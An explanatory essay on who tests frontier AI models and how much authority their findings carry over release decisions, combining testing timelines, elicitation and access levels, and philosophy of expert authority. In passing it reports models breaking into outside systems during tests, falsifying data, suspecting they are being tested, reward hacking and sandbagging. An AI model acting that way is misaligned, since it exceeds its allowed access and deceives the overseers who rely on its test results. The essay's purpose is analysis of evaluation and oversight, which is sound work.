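# The authority of AI evaluation bodies over model release decisions

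## Who tests frontier AI models and who decides to release them

AI evaluation bodies are organisations and teams that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws or helping with weapons work, and for weaknesses in the protections around those abilities. Governments run some of them, others are nonprofits or commercial firms, and staff at the companies that build the models do much of the testing. Few evaluation bodies can forbid a release, but their findings help determine whether a model is released, when, and in what form.

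Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The developer, the company that trains the model, normally decides whether to release it. A release gives people outside the company access to the model through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software use it). In a limited release, the developer gives access only to chosen users, or reserves some functions for them.

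Staff and automated systems inside the company often use a model before any of this happens, and that internal use also carries risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluator Apollo Research, has argued that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a badly behaved model can do damage during training or internal tests, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

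### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. The simplest kind is a set of automatically scored questions. In a more demanding kind, the model gets software tools and must complete a long task, such as breaking into a computer and finding hidden text. Evaluators also have specialists probe the model by hand, and they run "uplift" studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have only internet search.

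The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of testing, lists the usual methods: better prompts, extra training on the task, software that lets the model use tools, and ways round the model's refusals. Refusals alone can change a score substantially. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 63 per cent on 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge relevant to making biological weapons, below the expert baseline of 80 per cent. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, to get an upper bound, the score rose to 90 per cent. For this reason some evaluators ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer any request, however harmful.

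A safeguard evaluation measures how well protections stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities. These protections include the model's refusals, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring, and account bans. Testers attack them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. Safeguard testers need the configuration that the public will receive, whereas capability testers want a version of the same model with the safeguards off.

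Most large developers tie these tests to a safety framework, a published policy that sets capability or risk thresholds and says what happens when a model reaches one. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Frameworks typically work in two stages, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The developer first assesses whether the model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

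The public learns about most of this from the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 presents the tests the company ran under its framework before deployment and its conclusion that the model was no more capable overall than one it already offered.

### The evaluators

The developer's own team has the most time with the model and knows it best, and it can run tests that few outsiders have the resources to run. OpenAI's staff set Astra to attack a widely used web browser, with up to 64 copies of the model working as assistants and no expert hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the normal protections. It took another 12 hours to produce one that worked on the official release. Outsiders sometimes check such work instead of repeating it. Before OpenAI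 published its open-weight model gpt-oss, its researchers retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and outside assessors reviewed the method over several weeks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says this was because few organisations beyond the major laboratories have the infrastructure for such an experiment. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessment can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it. The Forum is an association of developers, but the gpt-oss case lends its view some support.

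Two government institutes do the best-known official testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department. Developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements allow for testing in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests for misuse in chemistry, biology and cyberattack, for autonomous behaviour, and for weak safeguards. A state body can use secret knowledge about real threats in its tests, which a private evaluator usually cannot. UK AISI has nonetheless declined to act as a certifier. It judged in *Early lessons* that the science is too young for anyone to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

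Outside government, evaluators tend to specialise. METR, a US nonprofit, studies how long and difficult a task a model can complete without human help. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, works on biological risk and wrote a virology test that OpenAI uses in its assessments. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model deceives its users or developers to pursue some other aim.

Irregular is a commercial security firm that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It gave Astra 226 problems in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Faculty, a British firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, works in the same commercial field.

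### One model from training to launch

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, and its system card allows a fairly close reconstruction of the sequence. The stages overlap in practice.

OpenAI's first decisions about Astra came well before launch and concerned the company's own use of the model. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing, and soon afterwards it concluded that Astra might reach "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its framework. It then required new models of this class to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits, before employees could use them. OpenAI restricted the use of Astra for a period before making it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. It also paused work that did not meet the new rules. At this stage, OpenAI made the decisions using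 evidence produced by its own staff.

Based on its internal capability tests, OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and High, the next level down, for biology and chemistry. It rated the model below High in the third category, the ability to speed up AI research. Outside testers also contributed evidence, but OpenAI assigned the levels.

Outside testers worked on versions that OpenAI supplied. SecureBio received a helpful-only version and ran its capability tests with the classifiers off. Apollo had a near-final version for three days, and on two of them it had fast access with the model's reasoning visible. Testers use their own methods and may tell the developer whatever they find, but OpenAI has its outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and reviews their publications before they appear. Testers also can't count on being asked to test a model. In September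 2026, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which relied on a Financial Times report with unnamed sources.

UK AISI gave Astra a hard simulated cybersecurity exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. The institute said Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, but could not yet tell how far this suspicion explained the behaviour.

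Apollo's figures looked better. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo warned against reading much into such low rates because Astra often showed awareness of being tested and the testing window was short.

OpenAI's staff then compiled an internal report on the safeguards. The system card gives only a summary of it. The company's Safety Advisory Group used the report to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The group's role at this stage is advisory, and the executives can decide without the agreement of any outside evaluator.

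OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 even though UK AISI had not been able to verify the final configuration. OpenAI reported that it had fixed a problem in the safeguards and that its own red-teaming had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for the model's safety. The episode shows that OpenAI could release the model with the outside check unfinished, though it isn't evidence that the safeguards failed.

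Executives also decide how to release a model. OpenAI first opened Astra to a limited set of organisations, then made it available to paying users and through the API. It planned to release the most advanced cybersecurity functions more narrowly at first, to a group of testers.

The system card appeared on 3 September, the day the rollout began, so readers outside OpenAI could not examine the full case for release beforehand. OpenAI wrote the card, including the summaries of outsiders' findings. Later that month, the company corrected some health scores after discovering a faulty test set-up, and it expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests.

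### From GPT-4 to the agreements of May 2026

Outside testing of this kind began with GPT-4. OpenAI started recruiting external experts in August 2022, before it launched the model in March 2023, and has used outside evaluators on its major models since. The British and American governments set up their AI Safety Institutes later in 2023 and renamed them in 2025 as political priorities changed.

The American institute, now CAISI, announced its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST. Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their earlier terms, so five major American developers now gave the government access before release. Their participation was voluntary, and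 CAISI still had no permanent basis in law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The White House completed a voluntary framework for such testing in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### How long outside testers get

Developers often do not disclose how long outsiders had to test a model. miclchen compiled the fullest public list of these testing periods, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with an AI model's help and spot-checked the entries against system cards and evaluators' reports. The list covers only cases with a published figure, so it may not represent the whole industry. The table's entries come from that list, except the figure for Astra, which comes from OpenAI's system card.

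| Model | Release | Evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

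The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluating most of the serious risks it covers. The evaluation of GPT-5 came closest to this. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025 and sent OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, which left six days for the results to affect the release decision.

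In *Early lessons*, UK AISI divided its work into tiers and gave planning figures for how long each takes. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Standard testing, which adds manual elicitation and some expert probing, takes one to two weeks. The deepest tier can include studies with human participants and takes several weeks. The institute may have become faster since, but on those figures the three working days it had with Claude Opus 4.6 would cover little more than the lightest tests. Apollo also had early access to that model but decided not to give a formal assessment, because developing the experiments it wanted would have taken too long.

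Each model also takes more work to test than before. Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on its use, and that larger tests use more and more computing power. Newer models also score so highly on the older tests that evaluators have to write harder ones. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a single unpublished software flaw, which can be used to build a hard cybersecurity test, costs $50,000 to $100,000. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said the testing windows are short and access is limited because companies grant access voluntarily, and testers who want to be invited again have to stay on good terms with them.

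## The difference between being believed and being obeyed

OpenAI had reason to believe what Astra's outside testers reported, but it did not have to follow their recommendations. Philosophers call the power to be believed epistemic authority and the power to be obeyed practical authority. For decisions about AI models, "decision authority" is a plainer name for practical authority.

An evaluator has epistemic authority for a person on some question if that person has a reason to believe an answer because the evaluator gave it. This authority extends only to certain people and subjects. Apollo Research's judgment may carry a lot of weight on whether a model deceives its users but very little on virology. A government minister also needs SecureBio's judgment on virology more than a virologist does.

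Decision authority is the power to settle whether a model is released, in what form, and whether it stays available. Those subject to such a decision must follow it even if they think it is mistaken. A developer that discovers a serious flaw in an evaluator's test no longer has a reason to believe the result. But if a regulator has banned the release because of that test, the developer must still hold the model back until the regulator or a court changes the order.

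Influence is broader than either kind of authority, since it covers anything that changes what a developer does. A critical report can delay a launch because executives fear bad publicity, even if nobody at the company believes the report.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and can use them to answer new questions. He distinguishes expertise from a reputation for it, which can be undeserved. An expert tester whom nobody has heard of has little epistemic authority, because other people have no reason yet to take the tester's word.

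Decision authority can exist without coercion, which means getting people to comply by force or threats. Governments usually back their decisions with penalties, but OpenAI's executives could set the date of Astra's launch because they run the company.

### What an order does to a person's own reasons

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, which he calls the service conception, is that authorities earn their position by helping the people under them do what those people already had reason to do.

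A person weighs an ordinary reason along with all the others. On Raz's account, an authority's order is a pre-emptive reason, which replaces some of the reasons the person would otherwise weigh. In the standard example, two firms disagree about a debt and agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling. The loser can't then refuse to pay because it still thinks its arguments were better, since the arbitrator's job was to weigh those arguments and the ruling replaces them. In the same way, a developer under a legitimate order to delay a model could not reopen the question by weighing the launch's commercial value again.

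Raz's test for whether someone deserves this kind of obedience is the normal justification thesis. An authority passes if a person is "likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by treating its directives as binding than by acting on those reasons directly (*The Morality of Freedom*, quoted in *Can Raz's Pre-Emption Thesis Survive under a Dworkinian Theory of Law*, 2021).

Every developer has a strong reason not to release a model that would help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose a developer would make fewer such mistakes over time by treating an evaluator's "no" as final than by judging each model itself. The thesis then supports the evaluator's authority over those decisions, even though the evaluator will sometimes be wrong. It does not support the evaluator's authority over pricing, or over risks that the evaluator understands no better than the developer does.

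Raz adds the condition that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. Most people, for example, would rather choose their own spouse than leave the choice to a matchmaker with a better record. A developer could hardly argue that deciding for itself is more important than getting the decision right when its model endangers strangers.

### Authority over belief

Linda Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, extends Raz's structure from action to belief. When I take someone as an epistemic authority, she argues, the authority's belief becomes my reason to believe the same thing and replaces my other reasons on the question. She gives two ways to justify this deference. I may judge conscientiously that I am more likely to reach a true belief by adopting the authority's view than by working the matter out myself. Or I may judge that a belief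 I get from the authority is more likely to survive my own careful reflection, now and later.

When I defer to an authority, I would have had the same reason to adopt its conclusion if it had reached the opposite one. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Zagzebski allows that even thermometers and satellite navigation systems can be authorities in this sense. By that standard, a well-made automatic test could be one too, although someone would still have to judge whether it measured the right thing.

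The parallel with Raz has critics. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls Zagzebski's view a "Hobbesian approach" and argues that replacing all of one's earlier reasons leads to bad results. Some philosophers object that a person who sets aside good evidence for a belief is worse placed than one who uses it. Others hold that we should treat experts as advisers and weigh their opinions along with everything else we know.

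How much this matters depends on who is listening to the evaluator. OpenAI had far more results of its own on Astra than Apollo could gather in its short time with the model. It would have been foolish for OpenAI to discard those results on Apollo's word, or to ignore Apollo altogether. The advisory model therefore fits developers better. A member of the public has no test results to set aside and loses almost nothing by deferring. The definition of epistemic authority given above fits both cases, because it requires only that the evaluator's word be a reason for belief, whether or not it replaces other reasons.

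Philosophers also disagree about how far practical and epistemic authority differ. One dispute is over what Raz calls the No Difference thesis, the claim that an authority only ever tells people to do what they already had reason to do. Raz rejects it. Arnon Keren, one of Zagzebski's critics, agrees with Raz about practical authority but thinks the thesis holds for epistemic authority. Zagzebski replies that it fails for both, because an authority's word gives a person a new kind of reason to believe.

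Keren's position has some merit when applied to evaluators. A model that can break into a power company's network could do so before anyone tested it, so developers already had reason to be careful. An order, by contrast, can create an obligation where none existed. No fact about AI makes 20 business days the correct length for a test, rather than 19 or 22, but a regulator with the power to set the length could make 20 days binding on every developer.

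### Accepted authority and legitimate authority

Authority is legitimate when there is a justification for it, and people's acceptance alone is not a justification. This applies to belief as well as to obedience. Journalists and officials might trust an evaluator with poor tests because its reports are confident and its staff are famous, and they might ignore a more careful one.

On Raz's account, the legitimacy of authority over decisions depends mainly on whether obedience helps people do what they have reason to do. Stephen Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that this is the wrong kind of reason to establish authority. Following a gifted accountant's instructions might improve my finances every year, which would be an excellent reason to take the advice but would not give the accountant a right to command me or to complain if I refused. Likewise, METR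 may be better than a developer at judging when a model can work dangerously long without supervision, but on Darwall's view it would need some further standing to demand that the developer obey.

Legislation is one source of that standing. In *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, Rondel (2012) argues that Raz's account cannot convincingly explain the nature and source of democratic authority. If he is right, a regulator's claim to obedience may rest partly on the elected body that created it. Citizens could then have reason to respect its decisions even where a private laboratory would have decided better. These objections seem sound, but results still matter. A properly appointed regulator that kept making worse decisions than the developers it supervised would have a poor claim to keep its role.

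The service conception also has a practical difficulty. Raz holds that people are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs about whether it is legitimate. Adriana Placani criticises his account for this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The condition is hard to meet in AI evaluation, where the people who need guidance usually cannot judge the tests.

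### Degrees of power over a release

An evaluator can have more or less power over what happens to a model. The table sets out five degrees, beginning with the weakest.

| Power | What the evaluator can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a finding | Tell the public what the model can do | Release the model and answer the criticism |
| Advising | Recommend a course before the decision | Reject the recommendation |
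| Triggering a duty | Report a result that obliges the developer to act, for example by adding safeguards | Release the model after meeting the duty |
| Certifying | Grant or refuse a statement that the model meets a standard | Release without the certificate, unless a law or contract requires one |
| Forbidding | Order the developer to hold the model back or withdraw it | Challenge the order |

OpenAI reviews what outside testers publish, so they don't have full power to publish, and its Safety Advisory Group can advise. Under OpenAI's framework, a finding that a model is Critical triggers duties, but the company's own staff made that finding for Astra. An outside evaluator would gain a great deal of power if its result alone could put a model over the Critical threshold. Even then, whoever set the threshold would already have decided how much risk to accept.

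Certifying can be a weaker or stronger power than forbidding, depending on whether the certificate is compulsory. An optional certificate mostly informs customers about the product, much like a published finding. A compulsory certificate can be stronger than a power to forbid, because a slow or underfunded evaluator delays releases when every model needs a certificate, but lets models through when developers may release anything that hasn't been banned. UK AISI's refusal to act as a certifier therefore affects its power as well as its scientific reputation.

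### Three imagined cases

Suppose every developer delays a model whenever a certain private evaluator advises it, although no law or contract requires this. Whether the evaluator has the power to decide on releases in practice depends on why the developers comply. If its findings persuade them, they believe the evaluator, and a developer may release a model against its advice the first time it fails to persuade. If they would delay even when unpersuaded, because they have come to treat its advice as final, they obey it. They might also delay only because they fear losing customers and insurers, in which case the evaluator has influence and much of the real power lies with the customers and insurers. An outsider could not tell these situations apart until the evaluator and a developer disagreed.

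A regulator might have the power to block any release but run no tests and read only what developers send it. It would have full decision authority but hardly any independent basis for epistemic authority. It could still pass Raz's test, because a regulator that doesn't profit from the launch might make better decisions than the developer from the same results. But it can correct only for how the developer weighs the evidence. If the developer tested the wrong version of the model or left out an awkward result, the regulator would share the error and give it official approval. Powers to inspect the data or repeat a few tests would help, since the regulator would then know some things first-hand.

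Finally, imagine an evaluator that finds a dangerous ability two weeks after launch. Its evidence is excellent and the developer accepts it at once. The delay doesn't reduce the evaluator's epistemic authority, but the finding can no longer affect the decision to launch. The developer's remaining options depend on how it released the model. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can add safeguards or switch the model off. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. METR's preliminary results on GPT-5, which reached OpenAI only days before launch, came close to being such a case.

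### The approval of aducanumab

In one case from medicine, the regulator with the power to decide went against the advice of experts. In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, after an early analysis suggested that they would fail. A later analysis with more data found that in one trial, patients on the high dose declined more slowly than patients on a placebo. The other trial had the same design and showed no benefit. Biogen applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it.

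The FDA put the evidence to an advisory committee of outside specialists in November 2020. Eleven members voted on four questions:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the favourable trial, taken alone, give strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a smaller, earlier trial give supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
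| Taking everything together, is it reasonable to treat the favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 through accelerated approval, a procedure open to drugs for serious diseases when a measurable biological change is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The agency acknowledged that the trials left the benefit uncertain. It reasoned that the drug consistently reduced amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and that this reduction was reasonably likely to help patients. It required Biogen to run a further trial to confirm the benefit. Three members of the agency's advisory committee resigned in protest at the approval.

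The committee's role was advisory, so the FDA acted within its legal powers. It is less clear whether the agency disbelieved its advisers. It more or less conceded their main point, that the trials had not established a benefit, when it chose accelerated approval, which did not require an established benefit. It had not asked the committee to vote on that standard. Because the decision-maker also chooses the questions, advisers can lose much of their influence even when the decision-maker respects their knowledge.

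The committee's judgement could still influence other people's decisions. In 2022 Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, limited its payments for aducanumab to patients in clinical trials. Medicare made its own assessment, so the committee's vote may not have been the cause. But its decision shows why a public expert opinion can matter even after the body that asked for it has decided against it, because others may have separate decisions to make.

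### How a layperson can choose between experts

A minister, a journalist or a customer who hears conflicting reports about a model faces what Goldman calls the novice/2-expert problem. The novice has no opinion on the subject, or none worth relying on, and must decide which of two supposed experts to trust. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts by "meta-experts" (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

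Before using any of these, the novice has to check that the experts really disagree. UK AISI's worrying figures for Astra and Apollo's better ones could both be right, because the two evaluators counted different kinds of misbehaviour.

Arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually can't tell whether the technical premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from watching experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly has no answer, that suggests the first knows more, though a fluent speaker can create the same impression. AI evaluation seldom includes such a debate, and readers of a system card may never see an evaluator question the developer's reply.

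Credentials are less help in judging AI evaluators than in judging doctors. Patients know from a doctor's licence that other doctors have examined the holder's competence. AI evaluation is too new to have a comparably established qualification. An official can ask whether an evaluator employs recognised specialists in virology or computer security, but a good virologist may know little about how to elicit a model's full capabilities.

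The agreement of several experts is more useful, provided that they reached it at least partly independently. Goldman shows why with a little probability theory. Let H be the claim that a model's safeguards work, and let X be an evaluator who endorses H. The weight of X's endorsement depends on how much likelier it is if H is true than if H is false:

P(X endorses H | H) ÷ P(X endorses H | not H)

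When a second evaluator, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply this by another ratio:

P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, and H) ÷ P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, and not H)

Suppose X endorses working safeguards 90 per cent of the time and faulty ones 30 per cent of the time. X's endorsement then triples the odds that the safeguards work. If Y tests them separately and is equally accurate, Y's agreement triples the odds again. But suppose Y only reads X's report and goes along with it 80 per cent of the time, whether the safeguards work or not. Y's agreement then multiplies the odds by 0.8 divided by 0.8, or one, so it adds no evidence.

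AI evaluators often fall between these extremes. A flaw in SecureBio's virology test, for example, could mislead both SecureBio and OpenAI. If a developer gave every tester the wrong version of a model, they could all make the same mistake even if they worked honestly. A novice should therefore ask who designed the test, who ran it and where the model came from before counting how many evaluators agree.

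Information about interests is often the easiest to get. Goldman cites a comparison by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. This doesn't prove that money changed anyone's conclusions, since companies may choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs, but a reader would be unwise to ignore it. Someone judging an AI evaluator can ask who paid for the work and whether the evaluator needs the developer's goodwill to be invited back. If every evaluator needs it, that answer won't help in choosing between them.

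Goldman thinks a person's track record may be the best evidence of their expertise. His example is a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in April 2130. Today only an astronomer can say whether the prediction is correct, but on the day anyone there will be able to check. Someone who keeps making such predictions successfully must know something that others do not. Goldman adds that once novices have checked a few experts this way, they can use them to find others, because proven experts can train and assess their colleagues.

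Some findings about AI models allow this kind of check. If an evaluator reports that a model can find serious flaws in a web browser, the browser's makers can later confirm that the flaws were real. A finding that a model is safe is much harder to verify. A year without a disaster may mean that the evaluator was right about the safeguards, or only that nobody capable tried to get past them. A correct warning may also never be confirmed, because a developer that takes it seriously will fix the problem before any harm occurs. By the time an evaluator has built up a track record, developers have already replaced the models it covers.

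Later critics of Goldman argue that his criteria cannot help novices, because applying them properly takes expertise. The objection is strongest for the criteria concerning arguments and independence, which require a reader to understand something about the tests. It is weaker for evidence of interests, which a reader may be able to find in a contract or a funding statement.

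## What a test result can and cannot justify

Even when the evaluator is trustworthy, how much its results show depends on whether the tasks measure the right ability, how hard the testers tried to bring it out, how many times they ran the test, how much access they had to the model, and whether anyone else can check the work.

### Tasks, effort and checking

A task is valid if a model needs the ability in question to succeed at it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the usual problems with validity. A model may have seen the answers in its training data, or may find them online during the test, so a high score reflects memory or search. It may also exploit a shortcut, such as a hidden file containing the solution, which is known as reward hacking. Scores can also be too low because the model refuses the task or the testers left out a file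 it needs.

The testers' effort matters just as much, and a lot of it goes into the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, tracks its work and lets it retry after a mistake. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's long cybersecurity exercises when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the important parts. A larger computing budget can also improve results. When UK AISI raised the budget on one of its cyber exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe a result like this as a lower bound on what the model can do.

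The right harness also depends on the claim. To compare two models, testers should use the same harness for both. To find the most a model can do, they should use whichever harness suits it best, and a score from a standard comparison may be well below that maximum. OpenAI has an interest in the choice of harness, since it asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own coding product. But its advice on lower bounds makes low danger scores less reassuring, which does not serve its commercial interest.

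Outsiders can check a test most easily if the evaluator publishes the tasks, but published tasks end up in training data and stop being valid, so evaluators keep many of them private. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of measurements, links to the analysis code and raw data, but some of the tasks are private, so outsiders can repeat the calculations but not the whole test.

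### Why success proves more than failure

If a model breaks into a test computer, the testers know it can do at least that. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found a way to bring it out.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have reached the maximum. The paper gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of one common type of software flaw. When another team put the same model in a better harness, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

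A little probability theory shows how much a negative result is worth. Suppose that 20 per cent of models of a certain kind have a dangerous capability. A test detects it in 70 per cent of the models that have it (the test's sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 per cent of the models that don't (its specificity). For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
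|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capability | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Lacks the capability | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Of the 820 models with a negative result, 60 have the capability anyway. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in probabilities:

P(capability | negative) = (0.20 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.06 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 7%

The negative result has cut the probability that the model is dangerous from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the test had a sensitivity of 95 per cent, it would miss 10 dangerous models, and the probability would fall to 10 in 770, or about 1.3 per cent.

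A positive result raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20 per cent to 78 (140 in 180). The result is not conclusive because 40 of the 180 are false alarms, but some tests produce almost none. A model can guess its way through a few multiple-choice questions, but it is very unlikely to write a working attack on a web browser by luck. If the test never gave a false alarm, a positive result would prove that the model was dangerous. A negative result would still leave a 7 per cent probability of danger, almost exactly as before, because 60 of the 860 models that passed would be dangerous.

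Nobody knows the sensitivity of most real tests. To measure it, evaluators would need models they already knew had the dangerous capability. A second test helps if it measures the capability in a different way. In the example, two independent negative results would lower the probability to about 2.4 per cent. But a second run with the same poor harness would probably miss the same models, so it would add little.

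A negative result is stronger evidence of safety when the concern is misuse by people. A dangerous ability that no attacker can elicit does no harm through misuse, so evaluators need only be better at elicitation than the attackers. They have some advantages, such as access to helpful-only versions of a model and the chance to train it further. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not a hostile state, and evaluators would lose much of their advantage if someone stole the model's weights. When testers fail to elicit a dangerous ability, the safest conclusion is therefore that people with no more skill, time and money would probably fail too. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a separate decision.

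### How many attempts are enough

In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated cyberattack in 3 of 10 attempts. This is an observed success rate of 30 per cent, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true rate. The exact binomial method, a standard way to calculate this uncertainty, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 7 to 65 per cent. If testers used this method repeatedly, at least 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true rate.

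The width of that interval doesn't matter if the question is only whether the model can complete the attack, because three successes show that it can, however many further attempts fail. But the width does matter to someone estimating how much the model would help a criminal. At a success rate of 7 per cent, an attacker would need about 15 attempts on average for one success, and at 65 per cent fewer than two. OpenAI suggests that evaluators report the expected cost of a success along with the success rate, because an attack that rarely succeeds can still be a serious threat if attempts are cheap.

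Small samples are most misleading when the model never succeeds. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate still reaches up to 31 per cent. The upper end would fall to about 1.2 per cent after 300 attempts with no successes.

Repeating one task also reveals little about how a model will do on others. METR looked at how a software agent built on GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator who ran one of these tasks a hundred times would have a precise estimate of the agent's success rate on that task but could be completely wrong about the others.

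### Three levels of access

How well testers can evaluate a model depends on what the developer lets them see, which the two usually settle by contract. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels (AL1 to AL3) that combine access to the model, information about it and time. "Black-box" testers can only send the model requests and read its responses. "Grey-box" testers can also see or change some of its inner workings, and "white-box" testers have full access to them. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

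| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What testers can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including the model's reasoning, a helpful-only version, and classifiers on or off | Outline of the training data, the model's standing instructions, the developer's statements about its own results, a description of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Whether there are obvious dangers or weaknesses |
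| AL2 | Grey-box: extra training on the testers' own data, and the probabilities behind each word the model produces | Detailed account of the developer's test methods and settings | At least 20 business days | A more reliable estimate of what the model can do, and how the safeguards stand up to targeted attack |
| AL3 | White-box: the model's internal states, and training towards any goal the testers choose | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate of the model's limits, and whether the developer's reported results are sound |

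Deeper access to a model improves a test mainly by making it more sensitive. Testers who can train the model further can bring out abilities that no prompt would reveal, and testers who can inspect its internal states may detect deliberate underperformance. Deeper access can also prevent false alarms, since testers who know more about the model and have time to repeat a test are less likely to overstate a danger.

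One kind of access cannot substitute for another. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, is very hard to find from outside, even with all the training data. Extensive internal reports are of little use to testers who have only three days to read them.

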